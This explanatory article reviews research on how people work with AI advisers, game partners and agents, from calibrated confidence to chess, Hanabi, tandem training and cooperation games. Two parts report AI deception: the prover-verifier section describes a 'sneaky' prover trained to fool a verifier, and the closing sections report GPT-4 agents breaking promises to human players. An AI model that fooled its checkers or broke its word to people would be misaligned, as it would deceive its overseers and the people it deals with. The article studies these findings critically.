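A developer can adjust the confidence an AI shows to suit the user without misstating it. Suppose that when an AI reports 70% confidence, it is right 70% of the time overall, but 80% of the time when the user is unsure and 60% when the user is confident. Showing 80% to unsure users and 60% to confident ones is more informative and still true. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) develops the theory behind this approach. In its experiments, people did relatively better on tasks where the AI's confidence fitted their own in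 the way the theory requires. The experiments do not show that improving the fit on a given task improves decisions.

### Advice that leans the other way

A designer could also change the AI's answers to offset a known human bias. This makes the AI less accurate, so it directly tests whether people sometimes work better with a less accurate AI.

Inaccurate advice can help when people average it with their own estimates. Suppose a person estimates a quantity as 60 when the truth is 50, and gives the AI's estimate equal weight. Accurate advice of 50 moves them to 55, while inaccurate advice of 40 moves them to 50, the correct answer.

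Shirasuna, Honda and Kagawa (2025), in *Effective but untrustworthy*, tested this with 512 people in Japan. Participants judged whether patterns of dark and light tiles, which stood for a patient's cells, were more than half dark, which meant the patient had a disease. They judged 82 patterns alone, then with an AI, then alone again. People tended to overestimate the dark area. The AI's threshold for reporting disease was 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% or 60% dark, so the AIs with the two highest thresholds had the opposite bias to people.

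The researchers focused on difficult patterns, which were between 43% and 53% dark. The AI's solo accuracy on these follows from its threshold.

| AI's threshold | AI's solo accuracy | People's accuracy with the AI | Point at which people switched to "disease" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 27% | 51.3% | 44.3% |
| 45% | 55% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| 50% (accurate) | 100% | 75.7% | 48.0% |
| 55% | 73% | 73.8% | 49.4% |
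| 60% | 73% | 70.2% | 49.2% |

Advice that leaned against people's bias reduced it, moving their switching point closer to 50%. But people made the most accurate decisions with the accurate AI. They were only slightly less accurate with the AI that had the 55% threshold, and that difference could be due to chance.

The choice of patterns also helped the AIs that leaned against the bias. Both of them answered "no disease" for every difficult pattern, which was right 73% of the time because most of those patterns were no more than half dark. It is more striking that people gained so little from an AI that was always right, which again suggests that they underused good advice.

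People who overestimated the dark area also tended to have less trust in the AIs with the opposite bias. After the AI was gone, those who had used the 55% version were right 72.3% of the time, compared with 70.7% for those who had used the accurate one. Shirasuna and colleagues suggest that the correction may last longer, but the difference is small and they measured it immediately afterwards. A designer would also need to know each user's bias, because the same advice would make someone with the opposite bias judge less accurately.

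### Explanations and sources

Explanations seem a more respectable way to influence people than false confidence, because a bad explanation might reveal that the answer is wrong. Many early studies found that explanations improved decisions, but their AIs were usually much more accurate than the people they advised, so an explanation that merely persuaded people to follow the AI would have looked helpful. In one study, people detected fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI that was right 87% of the time.

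Bansal, Wu and colleagues therefore used AIs about as accurate as people in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Their 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as the words that had most influenced the AI.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% with explanations of the AI's chosen answer. No kind of explanation did significantly better than showing only the AI's confidence in any of the tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted more of its answers in both cases.

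Book reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. People found most of these mistakes easy to recognise, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they learned to be wary after seeing them. The researchers also tried explanations that argued for the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less in those cases, but they also needed to know the right answer to correct its mistakes, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

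Language models usually explain their answers in fluent prose. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Some answers came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

| What came with the answer | Accuracy when the AI is right | Correction rate |
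|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations again increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of those that language models provide. Contradictions also helped people notice errors. Participants accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent.

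Whether explanations or sources lead to better decisions depends on how accurate the AI is. If the rates in the table stayed fixed, people would be right more often with sources alone than with explanations alone when the AI was right less than about 75% of the time. With a more accurate AI, they would be right more often with explanations alone, even though they would catch barely half as many of its errors as with sources alone. This advantage of the more persuasive format would grow as the AI improved.

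In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people became more confident after seeing explanations, but were no more accurate than after seeing the AI's prediction alone.

### Judging separately and breaking ties

People can also combine their judgement with an AI's without receiving advice. *Beyond AI advice* examines a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person judges the case independently and breaks the tie.

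If all three judge independently, people are right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *a*, then

joint accuracy = *p* · *a* + *p*² · (1 − *a*) + *p* · (1 − *p*) · *a*

The three terms cover cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the tiebreaker agrees, and where only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees. With *p* at 70% and *a* at 80%, the method is right 82.6% of the time. With *p* at 51% and *a* at 87%, it is right only 69.5% of the time, because the tiebreaker is barely more accurate than chance.

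The researchers tested the method on ten existing datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. They simulated the tiebreaker method by pairing up the answers of people who had not seen AI advice, then compared the results with the decisions of people who had. The tiebreaker method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points overall.

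People who received the AI's advice mostly kept their own answers when it disagreed with them. They adopted 34% of its correct answers and rejected 80% of its wrong ones. Tiebreakers confirmed 71% of the AI's correct answers but rejected only 47% of its wrong ones. They rejected so few because the cases the AI got wrong were often hard for people too, which the formula doesn't account for.

The tiebreaker method still scored higher because the AI was usually right when it disagreed with the first person. In every 100 cases, there were about 21 disagreements in which the AI was right and 13 in which it was wrong.

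| How the disagreement ends | Correct when the AI is right (21 cases) | Correct when the AI is wrong (13 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with advice decides | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Tiebreaker decides | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| AI's answer always stands | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The last row shows that, on these averages, using the AI's answer in every disagreement would have worked as well as asking a second person. Tiebreakers were only slightly better than people with advice at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. They sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, a gap of 18 points, compared with 14 for people with advice. Most of their advantage came from siding with the AI more often. Exaggerating the AI's confidence also makes people side with it more often, but the tiebreaker method does this without misleading anyone.

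The method needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Some of its advantage may come from that extra person, since the people who received advice worked alone. It also did worse than advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons, all on fake hotel reviews, which people could barely detect on their own.

When the AI was wrong, the method's decisions were right about 12 percentage points less often than those of people with advice, so the method protects less well against an AI's errors.

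## Shared tasks in which a stronger AI makes a worse partner

In the studies of advisers, a person judges a finished answer from an AI. In other tasks, the person and the AI take turns, as when a driver takes the wheel from a self-driving car or a programmer continues a file that an AI began. Whoever takes over has to continue from where the other stopped. The AI's best next step may lead to a situation that only the AI can handle.

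An invented example shows how sharing control with a weaker player can reverse the ranking of two partners. Suppose a strong and a weak player share one side of a game, and a coin flip decides who makes each move. A bold move wins 70% of the time if the strong player moves next, but 30% if the weak player does. A quiet move wins 60% of the time if the strong player moves next and 50% if the weak player does. A strong player who controls every move should choose the bold one. With the coin flip, the bold move wins 50% of the time and the quiet one 55%, so a program that prefers the quiet move will do better in shared games even though it does worse in ordinary ones.

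### Two chess programs on one side

Hamade and colleagues built chess programs that choose moves in this way. As in Bansal and colleagues' team-utility training, they aimed for the best team result, even if the programs became worse on their own. The weak junior was Maia, a program that imitates human players, here those at about the 20th percentile on Lichess. Each new senior and its Maia played against Leela and another copy of Maia. Even with limited search, Leela was stronger than any human.

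The teams played two kinds of game. In the first, a coin flip decided who made each move, and the partners could not consult. In the second, which people also play and call "hand and brain", the senior named a type of piece, such as a knight, and the junior chose a move with it. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he names the piece for a weaker partner, he often picks a worse move that suits the partner better.

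The researchers designed three seniors. Tree is Maia with a search added, so it looks ahead assuming everyone will play like Maia. Expector predicts the next two moves for each player who might make them, then picks the option with the best average chance of winning. Attuned is Leela after further training on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

The table gives each senior's share of the points, with a draw counting as half a win. As a control, Maia also played the senior's role.

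| Senior | Coin-flip game | Piece-naming game | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (coin-flip version), 4.5% (piece-naming version) |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

Teams with any of the three new seniors beat Leela's team in both games, but being weaker was not enough to make a senior useful. When Maia was the senior, it matched its junior perfectly in skill and style, yet their team lost badly. In the piece-naming game, the junior did better with no senior than with a weak one. Maia scored 40% when it chose its moves on its own, but 27.5% against the same opponents when a second Maia named the piece.

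Playing well alone conflicted somewhat with playing well with Maia. The researchers trained a version of Attuned that learned only from Leela's moves in the training games and ignored Maia's. It scored 36.5% against Leela in ordinary chess, far more than the standard version, but 52% in the coin-flip game, where the standard version scored 55%. So a senior could recover much of its solo strength and still be a slightly better partner than Leela.

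### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

In the coin-flip games, Expector's moves reduced its team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points each, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But the moves of Expector's junior reduced it by an average of 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's junior. The two juniors were the same program, so the difference came from the positions they faced.

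Only some of this came from helping a partner, because Expector also set traps for the other team's junior. To separate the two effects, Hamade and colleagues built one version that looked only for traps, which scored 62.5%, and another that looked only for ways to help its own junior, which scored 57.0%. A person who shares a task with an AI usually has no opposing team with a weak member to trap, so 57.0% is the better guide to what helping was worth.

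There is even less evidence that the other seniors helped their juniors. The researchers found no sign that Attuned's moves improved its junior's next move, although both Attuned and Tree seem to have steered games towards positions where their juniors later did well. In the piece-naming game, only Expector's instructions improved its junior's moves. Tree had the best result even though its junior played slightly worse moves than it would have chosen freely, because Tree gained more from the mistakes it caused on the other side.

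### A partner suited to one kind of player

Hamade and colleagues also paired the seniors with juniors they had not been designed for. Some seniors designed for the weak Maia did worse than Leela when paired with a stronger Maia that imitates players rated 1900. Tree fell to 41.5% in the coin-flip game and Attuned to 37.5% in the piece-naming game. All the seniors designed for the stronger Maia still beat Leela when paired with the weak one, scoring between 51% and 57%. The researchers suspect that seniors designed for weak players take more risks to set traps, and that these risks backfire when better players avoid the traps. If so, a designer who is unsure of a partner's skill should slightly overestimate it.

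Expector often worked well with only an approximate model of its partner. The researchers tested it with 23 programs that each imitated a particular person, and Expector predicted their moves using a general model of players with a similar rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it clearly beat Leela's team in 18 of the 23 cases.

The Expectors did badly with partners that matched the skill but not the style of the ones they were designed for. A weakened version of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, plays about as well as the weak Maia but chooses very different moves. The Expector designed for Maia scored 44% when this version of Stockfish was its junior partner, and an Expector designed for Stockfish did equally badly with Maia. So an AI trained alongside a weak program will not necessarily suit equally weak people. Maia at least imitates people, but no people played in these experiments.

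### Strong partners that people dislike

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) tested two AI partners with 29 people. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which two players try to stack cards of five colours in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. They can use a turn to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number, but these hints are limited and players may not say anything else. Good players therefore look for meaning in every choice their partner makes.

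One partner was SmartBot, which follows rules that a programmer wrote using common human conventions. The other was Other-Play, which learned by reinforcement learning, trying many actions and repeating those that earned the most reward. Its developers had designed it to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whose researchers ran the experiment, Other-Play had helped set a record score for two AI agents that had never played together. In earlier tests it averaged 22.5 points with unfamiliar AI partners, but only 15.8 with people.

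Each participant played three games with each partner, without knowing which was which. Siu and colleagues expected Other-Play's teams to score higher, but found no significant difference (p = 0.71). The experiment was small and the luck of the cards varied from game to game, so it could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. Other-Play's advantage did not clearly carry over to people, but the experiment does not show that people scored worse with it.

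The ratings were much less even. On average, people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* states that all 29 people preferred SmartBot, but the paper reports only the average preference. Even people who did very well with Other-Play disliked it. One scored 70 out of 75 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference.

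Other-Play's moves often made no sense to the person. It was trained on the assumption that its partners had learned to play in a similar way, and some versions had developed private conventions, such as using a colour hint to tell the partner to discard their fifth card. A person could discover such a convention only by watching for a long time. Other-Play also failed to act on hints that people thought were clear. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away", and stopped seeing any point in the game.

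MIT reports that strange or seemingly illogical moves damaged trust the most, especially when they had no obvious benefit. In 2016, commentators thought one of the best moves by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, was a mistake. That move could work without the opponent understanding it, but in Hanabi a clever move may be useless if the partner misreads it.

The 19 people who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play more harshly than the ten novices did, but the two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, and an unpredictable partner makes that knowledge less useful. This is a concern for AI that checks or shares specialists' work, because specialists may be the first to give up on it. Ross Allen, one of the researchers, expects people would accept odd moves if the AI could explain them afterwards.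 They might, but the experiments with advisers found that explanations also tend to make people accept bad advice.

The 2021 experiment included only one learned partner, so it cannot show how people react to learned partners in general. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested 241 people with eight AI partners, five of which were trained by reinforcement learning. A team's score again predicted only weakly which partners people liked.

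The larger study looked for measures of an AI's play that could predict which AIs people would prefer before anyone played with them. An AI's performance with unrelated AIs predicted these preferences better than its score with people did. So did how rarely it made moves that looked irrational, such as discarding a card it already knew it could play. Many of these moves really are mistakes, so a developer could train an AI to avoid them without making it weaker.

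### Training a language model with a weaker partner

Language models now solve many problems by writing out long chains of reasoning, and developers improve them with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. That reward doesn't require the reasoning to be legible, meaning that a weaker reader can follow, predict or check it. West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) adapted the coin-flip game to add this requirement in *Tandem Training for Language Models*. They count reasoning as intelligible to a weaker model if that model can take over partway through without ruining the answer.

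The senior and the junior receive the same maths problem and write one solution together. Before each new word, a coin flip decides which one writes it, and both see everything written so far. If a program finds that the final answer is right, training makes the senior more likely to write similar text in future. The junior never changes, so the senior can earn more rewards only by solving problems in a way that the junior can continue.

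West and colleagues tried this on school maths problems with two versions of Llama 2, a small model from 2023. The senior had special training on such problems and solved 39% of them, compared with 24% for the junior. It had also learned to repeat every calculation inside double angle brackets, which the junior did not. After 20 rounds of tandem training, the share of the senior's answers containing these brackets had fallen from 99% to zero. When the junior worked in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, the senior switched from English to that language.

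The senior's accuracy fell to 33% over the same 20 rounds and then declined further. The cause was probably a flaw in the training method rather than writing for a weaker partner. The method used only correct answers, so training drifted towards easy problems. When the researchers trained the senior by the same method without a junior, accuracy fell from 40% to 34% and the brackets stayed. When they changed the method, accuracy fell much less and the brackets still disappeared.

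It is less clear why the senior stopped using the brackets. They caused trouble at handoffs, which may be the reason, but the main experiments also trained the senior to reproduce the junior's words in correct answers, so it may have just copied the junior's style. A later study avoided this problem by updating the senior only on words it had written itself.

### More accurate handoffs at no clear cost

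In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested tandem training with a more modern method and harder problems from maths competitions. Their senior and junior both began as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. The senior improved during training while the junior stayed the same.

They considered flipping the coin once per sentence, but a senior could then keep control by never ending its sentences. The system instead flipped the coin at each new word, because it is much harder to write without starting new words. Mathematical formulas can run long without a new word, so the system also flipped the coin after 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) if no new word had begun.

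For each problem, the pair wrote eight solutions. Each earned 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, whoever had written the decisive step. The training method compares each solution with the average of its group. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get a score of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, before rescaling. Call the rescaled score *A*, and let *p* be the probability that the senior gave to a token. In simplified form, training then minimises the sum of

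for tokens the senior wrote: −*A* · log *p*

for tokens the junior wrote: 0

The junior's words thus affect the reward but the senior does not learn to copy them.

Jiao and colleagues then had the trained senior solve problems both alone and with the junior, switching between the two after each reasoning step. The table gives the share of problems answered correctly at least once in four attempts, averaged over four sets of problems. The last column shows how badly the junior predicted the senior's reasoning, so lower is better.

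| Senior's training | Alone | With the junior | Share of solo result kept | Junior's prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% | 0.129 |
| Ordinary, stopped earlier | 53.1% | 50.6% | 95.2% | 0.114 |
| Ordinary, held close to the junior | 50.2% | 49.2% | 98.0% | 0.114 |
| Tandem | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% | 0.118 |

Working alone, the tandem-trained senior did about as well as the ordinary one; the 0.7-point difference is well within the margin of error. It kept almost all of that accuracy when the junior took over half the reasoning. The gain in shared accuracy was 2.3 points, smaller than the comparison of 99.8% with 94.3% might suggest. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, although the researchers left the largest of the four problem sets out of their significance tests.

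The third row of the table, a counterpart to the chess control, shows what happened when the researchers penalised the senior for departing from what the junior would have written. The senior became more predictable but less accurate. The pair did worse than with any other senior, so staying close to a weak partner did not replace learning to work with it.

Legibility improved only slightly. The prediction error, which is the average negative log of the probability that the junior gave to each token the senior wrote, fell from 0.129 to 0.118. This means that the geometric average of that probability rose from about 88% to 89%. Tandem training also ran for fewer steps than ordinary training. When the researchers stopped ordinary training at the same point, the resulting model's reasoning was slightly easier for the junior to predict than the tandem-trained model's, though less accurate. The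 results are therefore weak evidence that tandem training itself makes reasoning more predictable, but better evidence that a model can become more accurate without becoming less predictable.

The change in style was easier to see. Ordinary training led the senior to use more headings, bold labels and dividing lines, while tandem training led it to use more phrases that connect one step to the next, such as "This gives". The junior's predictions improved most at steps that depended on earlier ones, such as "So L=3 works", and hardly at all at steps that made sense on their own.

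Jiao and colleagues point out that a successful handoff does not prove that the junior understood the senior's work. The junior might have corrected the senior's errors or solved part of the problem independently. Their junior was also an earlier version of the senior, so it probably found the senior's habits easier to follow than a person would. The pair never did better than the senior alone, so tandem training is useful only when handoffs are unavoidable or when someone needs to follow the reasoning.

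### The accuracy cost of checkable answers

An earlier attempt to make reasoning legible had a much clearer drawback. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get the right answers to school maths problems. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

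The researchers then trained the model, called the prover, against a much smaller one, called the verifier, which learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover earned rewards in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. The researchers then retrained the verifier with the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and repeated the cycle.

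By the end, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those of the original model, and the prover solved many more problems than the original. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%.

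A gap that large is hard to make up by checking. If people keep 95% of the legible model's correct answers, then by the formula for joint accuracy they would have to correct more than 57% of its wrong answers to beat the other model working alone. To correct an answer, they need to find the right one as well as notice the error. The more legible model may still be the better choice where a wrong answer does serious harm and people can discard it.

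Kirchner and colleagues warn that they may have overestimated how much accuracy is lost by making solutions easy to check, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation to the reader. One model also played both the helpful and the sneaky role, which may have reduced its accuracy. Tandem training loses little accuracy, but this does not contradict their result, because it has no opponent and does not require every solution to be easy to check. It also tests whether a partner can continue the model's reasoning rather than catch its mistakes.

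As in chess, training with a weaker partner worked only when that partner was suitable. A verifier about as large as the prover led to accurate but hard-to-read solutions, and an extremely small one led to solutions that were neither accurate nor readable. The training also made the sneaky solutions harder for people to catch, although this finding comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as flawed.

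Kim and Lee tried to avoid this drawback by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answer. They again used small models and school maths problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| The same model with a translator | 56.9% |
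| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator preserved the answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. In the last row, the loss of accuracy appears even larger than in 2024, but Kim and Lee did not let that model reason before writing its checkable solution, and they acknowledge that this may have been a main cause of the gap. They observed that translation made the text shorter and better organised, but they did not test whether people found it easier to check.

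Even a perfect translation can show that an answer is right but may not show how the solver reached it. Someone checking whether a model is reasoning dangerously would still have to read the original.

### Reasoning in the strongest models

That original reasoning may be getting harder to read. Jiao and colleagues cite several reports from the past two years. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model trained by reinforcement learning, produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages without being asked to. The ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used its own algebraic shorthand to plan moves in the foundation's puzzle games. Another group extracted hidden reasoning from commercial models and found that parts of it were obscure when the tasks were difficult. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued more generally that models become harder to interpret as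 they become more capable.

These reports cover particular models and tasks, and they do not measure how quickly reasoning is becoming less legible or how common the problem is. Removing every unusual phrase could also reduce accuracy. Jiao and colleagues cite analyses that trace part of the gain from reinforcement learning to the places where a model departs furthest from its earlier way of writing. Their own senior became less accurate when they held it close to the junior, which is consistent with this.

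Tandem training avoided that drop in a small model whose answers were capped at 3,000 tokens during training. A much stronger model might depend more on its private shorthand, so making it readable could cause a larger drop. Training such a model to work with people would also require a junior that makes the mistakes people make. Chess has Maia, which imitates players of a chosen strength, but Jiao and colleagues know of no model that similarly imitates people at different skill levels in general reasoning.

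## Games in which people choose whether to cooperate with an AI

In Hanabi and shared chess, both partners want the same result. But a driver who lets a self-driving car in from a side road loses time to help someone else. Economists study such choices with games in which one player can gain by making the other worse off. In these games, an imperfect AI is one that breaks a promise or makes a move that looks pointless.

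The table shows the points in a version of the prisoner's dilemma from Wang, Song and colleagues' *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), with the participant's points first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Participant cooperates | 70, 70 | 10, 80 |
| Participant defects | 80, 10 | 40, 40 |

A participant earns more by defecting whatever the partner does. Defecting earns 80 instead of 70 if the partner cooperates, and 40 instead of 10 if the partner defects. But if both defect, they get 40 each, when they could have had 70 each by cooperating. Many people cooperate anyway, even with strangers they will never meet again. They do so less often when the partner is a machine, a difference researchers call the machine penalty.

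### Distrust or exploitation

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they mind less about taking advantage of it. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, tested both explanations on Americans. In their clearest experiment, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first got nothing. Second players chose 70 points each 75% of the time when the first player was human and 34% of the time when it was an AI. Beforehand, 79% had predicted that the human would cooperate and 83% that the AI would. By the time they chose, they knew that the first player had cooperated, so distrust cannot explain the gap.

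The penalty was smaller in the prisoner's dilemma, where 49% cooperated with a human and 36% with an AI. The evidence for this penalty is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers used a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06. In another game, a player who defected against a cooperative partner earned fewer points than by cooperating, but more than the partner. In that game, 80% cooperated with an AI and 86% with a human, a difference that could be due to chance. So people seem to have cared more about earning points than about beating an AI.

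Exploiting an AI is not obviously wrong. An AI that has no feelings doesn't care about losing points, and Karpus and colleagues accept that taking them may often be rational. Exploitation matters more when the AI acts for someone else, as a self-driving car does for its passengers.

The penalty also varies between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan.

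| Game | Country | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second player returning a favour | United States | 75% | 34% |
| Second player returning a favour | Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Japan | 41% | 42% |

Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. Karpus and colleagues conclude that people in Japan do not exploit AI more than they exploit humans. The difference between the countries is fairly secure, although it comes mostly from the first game. The conclusion about Japan is less secure, because the experiment is too small to distinguish a ten-point gap in the first game from chance.

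### What happens when people know the partner is a bot

All those games lasted one round. A bot that meets the same person repeatedly can give that person an incentive to cooperate. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), 698 people each played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one partner, either another person or a learning algorithm that rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished prolonged defection. The researchers told about half of each group the truth about whether their partner was human and lied to the rest.

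People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the bot and 41% with another person. Cooperation between people declined over the game, while cooperation with the bot stayed steady. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot, even if the partner was human. As a result, people at first cooperated much less with a partner they knew was a bot than with one they knew was human. This gap closed only near the end, because cooperation between people had fallen by then. The researchers also told 190 other participants that people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human, but this advice made essentially no difference.

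People may cooperate less just because they suspect that others are consulting an AI. In an experiment from Atella-Suri and Kube's *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (2026), each member of a group of four had 20 tokens and could put any number into a shared pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 to each member, so each contribution benefited the group but left the contributor worse off. People who could not use AI contributed 9.53 tokens on average when nobody in the group could use it and 7.39 when some of the others could, a drop of 22%.

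### Agents that sometimes break their promises

*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence that an imperfect partner can remove the penalty. It is the published version of their 2024 paper. The 1,152 participants, all students in China, played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner. Before choosing, each player sent two messages and could promise to cooperate, but promises were not binding.

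Some participants played with other people, and the rest played with one of three kinds of agent, all built on GPT-4. The researchers told the cooperative agents to maximise both players' points and the selfish agents to maximise only their own. They told the fair agents to maximise their own points while also caring about fairness and the other player, though less than about themselves. They did not tell any agent to make, keep or break a promise.

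Half the participants knew whether their partners were people or "intelligent machines", while the other half knew only that a partner might be either. The table shows how much less participants cooperated with each agent than people cooperated with each other, in standard deviations, a measure of how much participants differ from one another.

| Agent | Kept its promises | Shortfall when people knew | Shortfall when people did not know |
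|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Usually | 0.11 (could be chance) | 0.07 (could be chance) |
| Cooperative | Almost always | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Selfish | Rarely | 0.97 | 0.46 |

Based on the researchers' test statistics, a randomly chosen person who knew they were playing with people would cooperate more than one who knew they were playing with cooperative agents about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. For fair agents, the figure is close to 50%. But with 144 participants in each group, the data are compatible with people truly cooperating less with fair agents than with other people, by about a third of a standard deviation. It is therefore safer to call the two levels of cooperation "comparable" than "equal".

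The cooperative agents' shortfall was much smaller among participants who did not know whether their partners were people or machines, so much of it may have come from labeling the agents as machines rather than from the agents' generosity. This fits the findings on exploitation. But in this half of the experiment, participants who played with people also knew that a partner might be a machine, which could have reduced cooperation between people and made the agents look better by comparison.

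People can cooperate more with an agent and still earn less. A participant whose partner always cooperates earns 70 or 80 points in every round, while a partner that breaks a promise can leave the participant with 10. As a hypothetical example, suppose people cooperate 40% of the time with an agent that always cooperates, and 50% of the time with a fair agent that cooperates 85% of the time. They earn 76 points a round with the first agent and 67.5 with the second. The two players together earn about 110 either way, so the fair agent, or whoever owns it, gains roughly what the participant loses.

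### Whether the broken promises did the work

Wang and colleagues also fitted a curve to all the games between people and agents, relating how often people cooperated to how often the agents broke promises. Cooperation first rose and then fell as agents broke more promises, and the fitted coefficients put the peak at about 18% of promises broken. This doesn't necessarily mean that an agent should sometimes betray its partners.

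The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because it didn't vary broken promises separately from everything else. An agent's instructions shaped its messages, the agreements it reached and its choices. Fair agents reached agreements to cooperate more often than any other partner, including people, and that alone could have encouraged cooperation. The earlier version of the paper stated that fair agents narrow the gap with people by cooperating conditionally. The published version offers this as a hypothesis and describes the findings as correlational.

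An unreliable partner should give self-interested players less reason to cooperate. A player gains 10 points by defecting rather than cooperating if the partner cooperates, and 30 if the partner defects. If the partner breaks 18% of its promises to cooperate, the average gain from defecting rises from 10 to 13.6. Any benefit from broken promises would therefore have to come from how people see the agents or what they think is normal.

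Expectations about others were the best predictor of cooperation. Participants with fair agents gave the highest estimates of how often other participants had cooperated, higher even than those given by participants in human pairs. But they gave these estimates after the game, and people who have cooperated may assume that others did too.

Game-theory specialists read the agents' written reasoning and judged that fair agents broke promises mainly to avoid being cheated or ending up with less than their partner. In simulations, the fair agents also cooperated less with selfish agents than with other partners. The broken promises may be a side effect of cooperating with those who seem likely to do the same, a policy that people recognise from one another. The bot in the 2019 experiment followed a similar policy and maintained cooperation without making any promises. If so, people were responding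 to an agent that was hard to exploit, and would have responded at least as well if it had always kept its word.

A further experiment could settle the matter by keeping the fair agents' messages but making half of those agents honour every agreement. Another group of people could play with cooperative agents that break one promise in six at random. If random betrayal raised cooperation, the imperfection itself would be the cause. Even then, the result might not generalise far beyond Chinese students and a 2023 model, given how much the penalty differs between the United States and Japan.

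### Random moves that free a stuck group

In an experiment on groups, *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) directly varied how imperfect the autonomous agents were. They placed people in networks of 20 positions. Each player chose one of three colours and could change it at any time. The group had five minutes to reach a state in which no two neighbours had the same colour, and the faster it succeeded, the more everyone earned. Players saw only their own colour and their neighbours'. Nobody had a reason to betray anyone, so the only difficulty was coordination.

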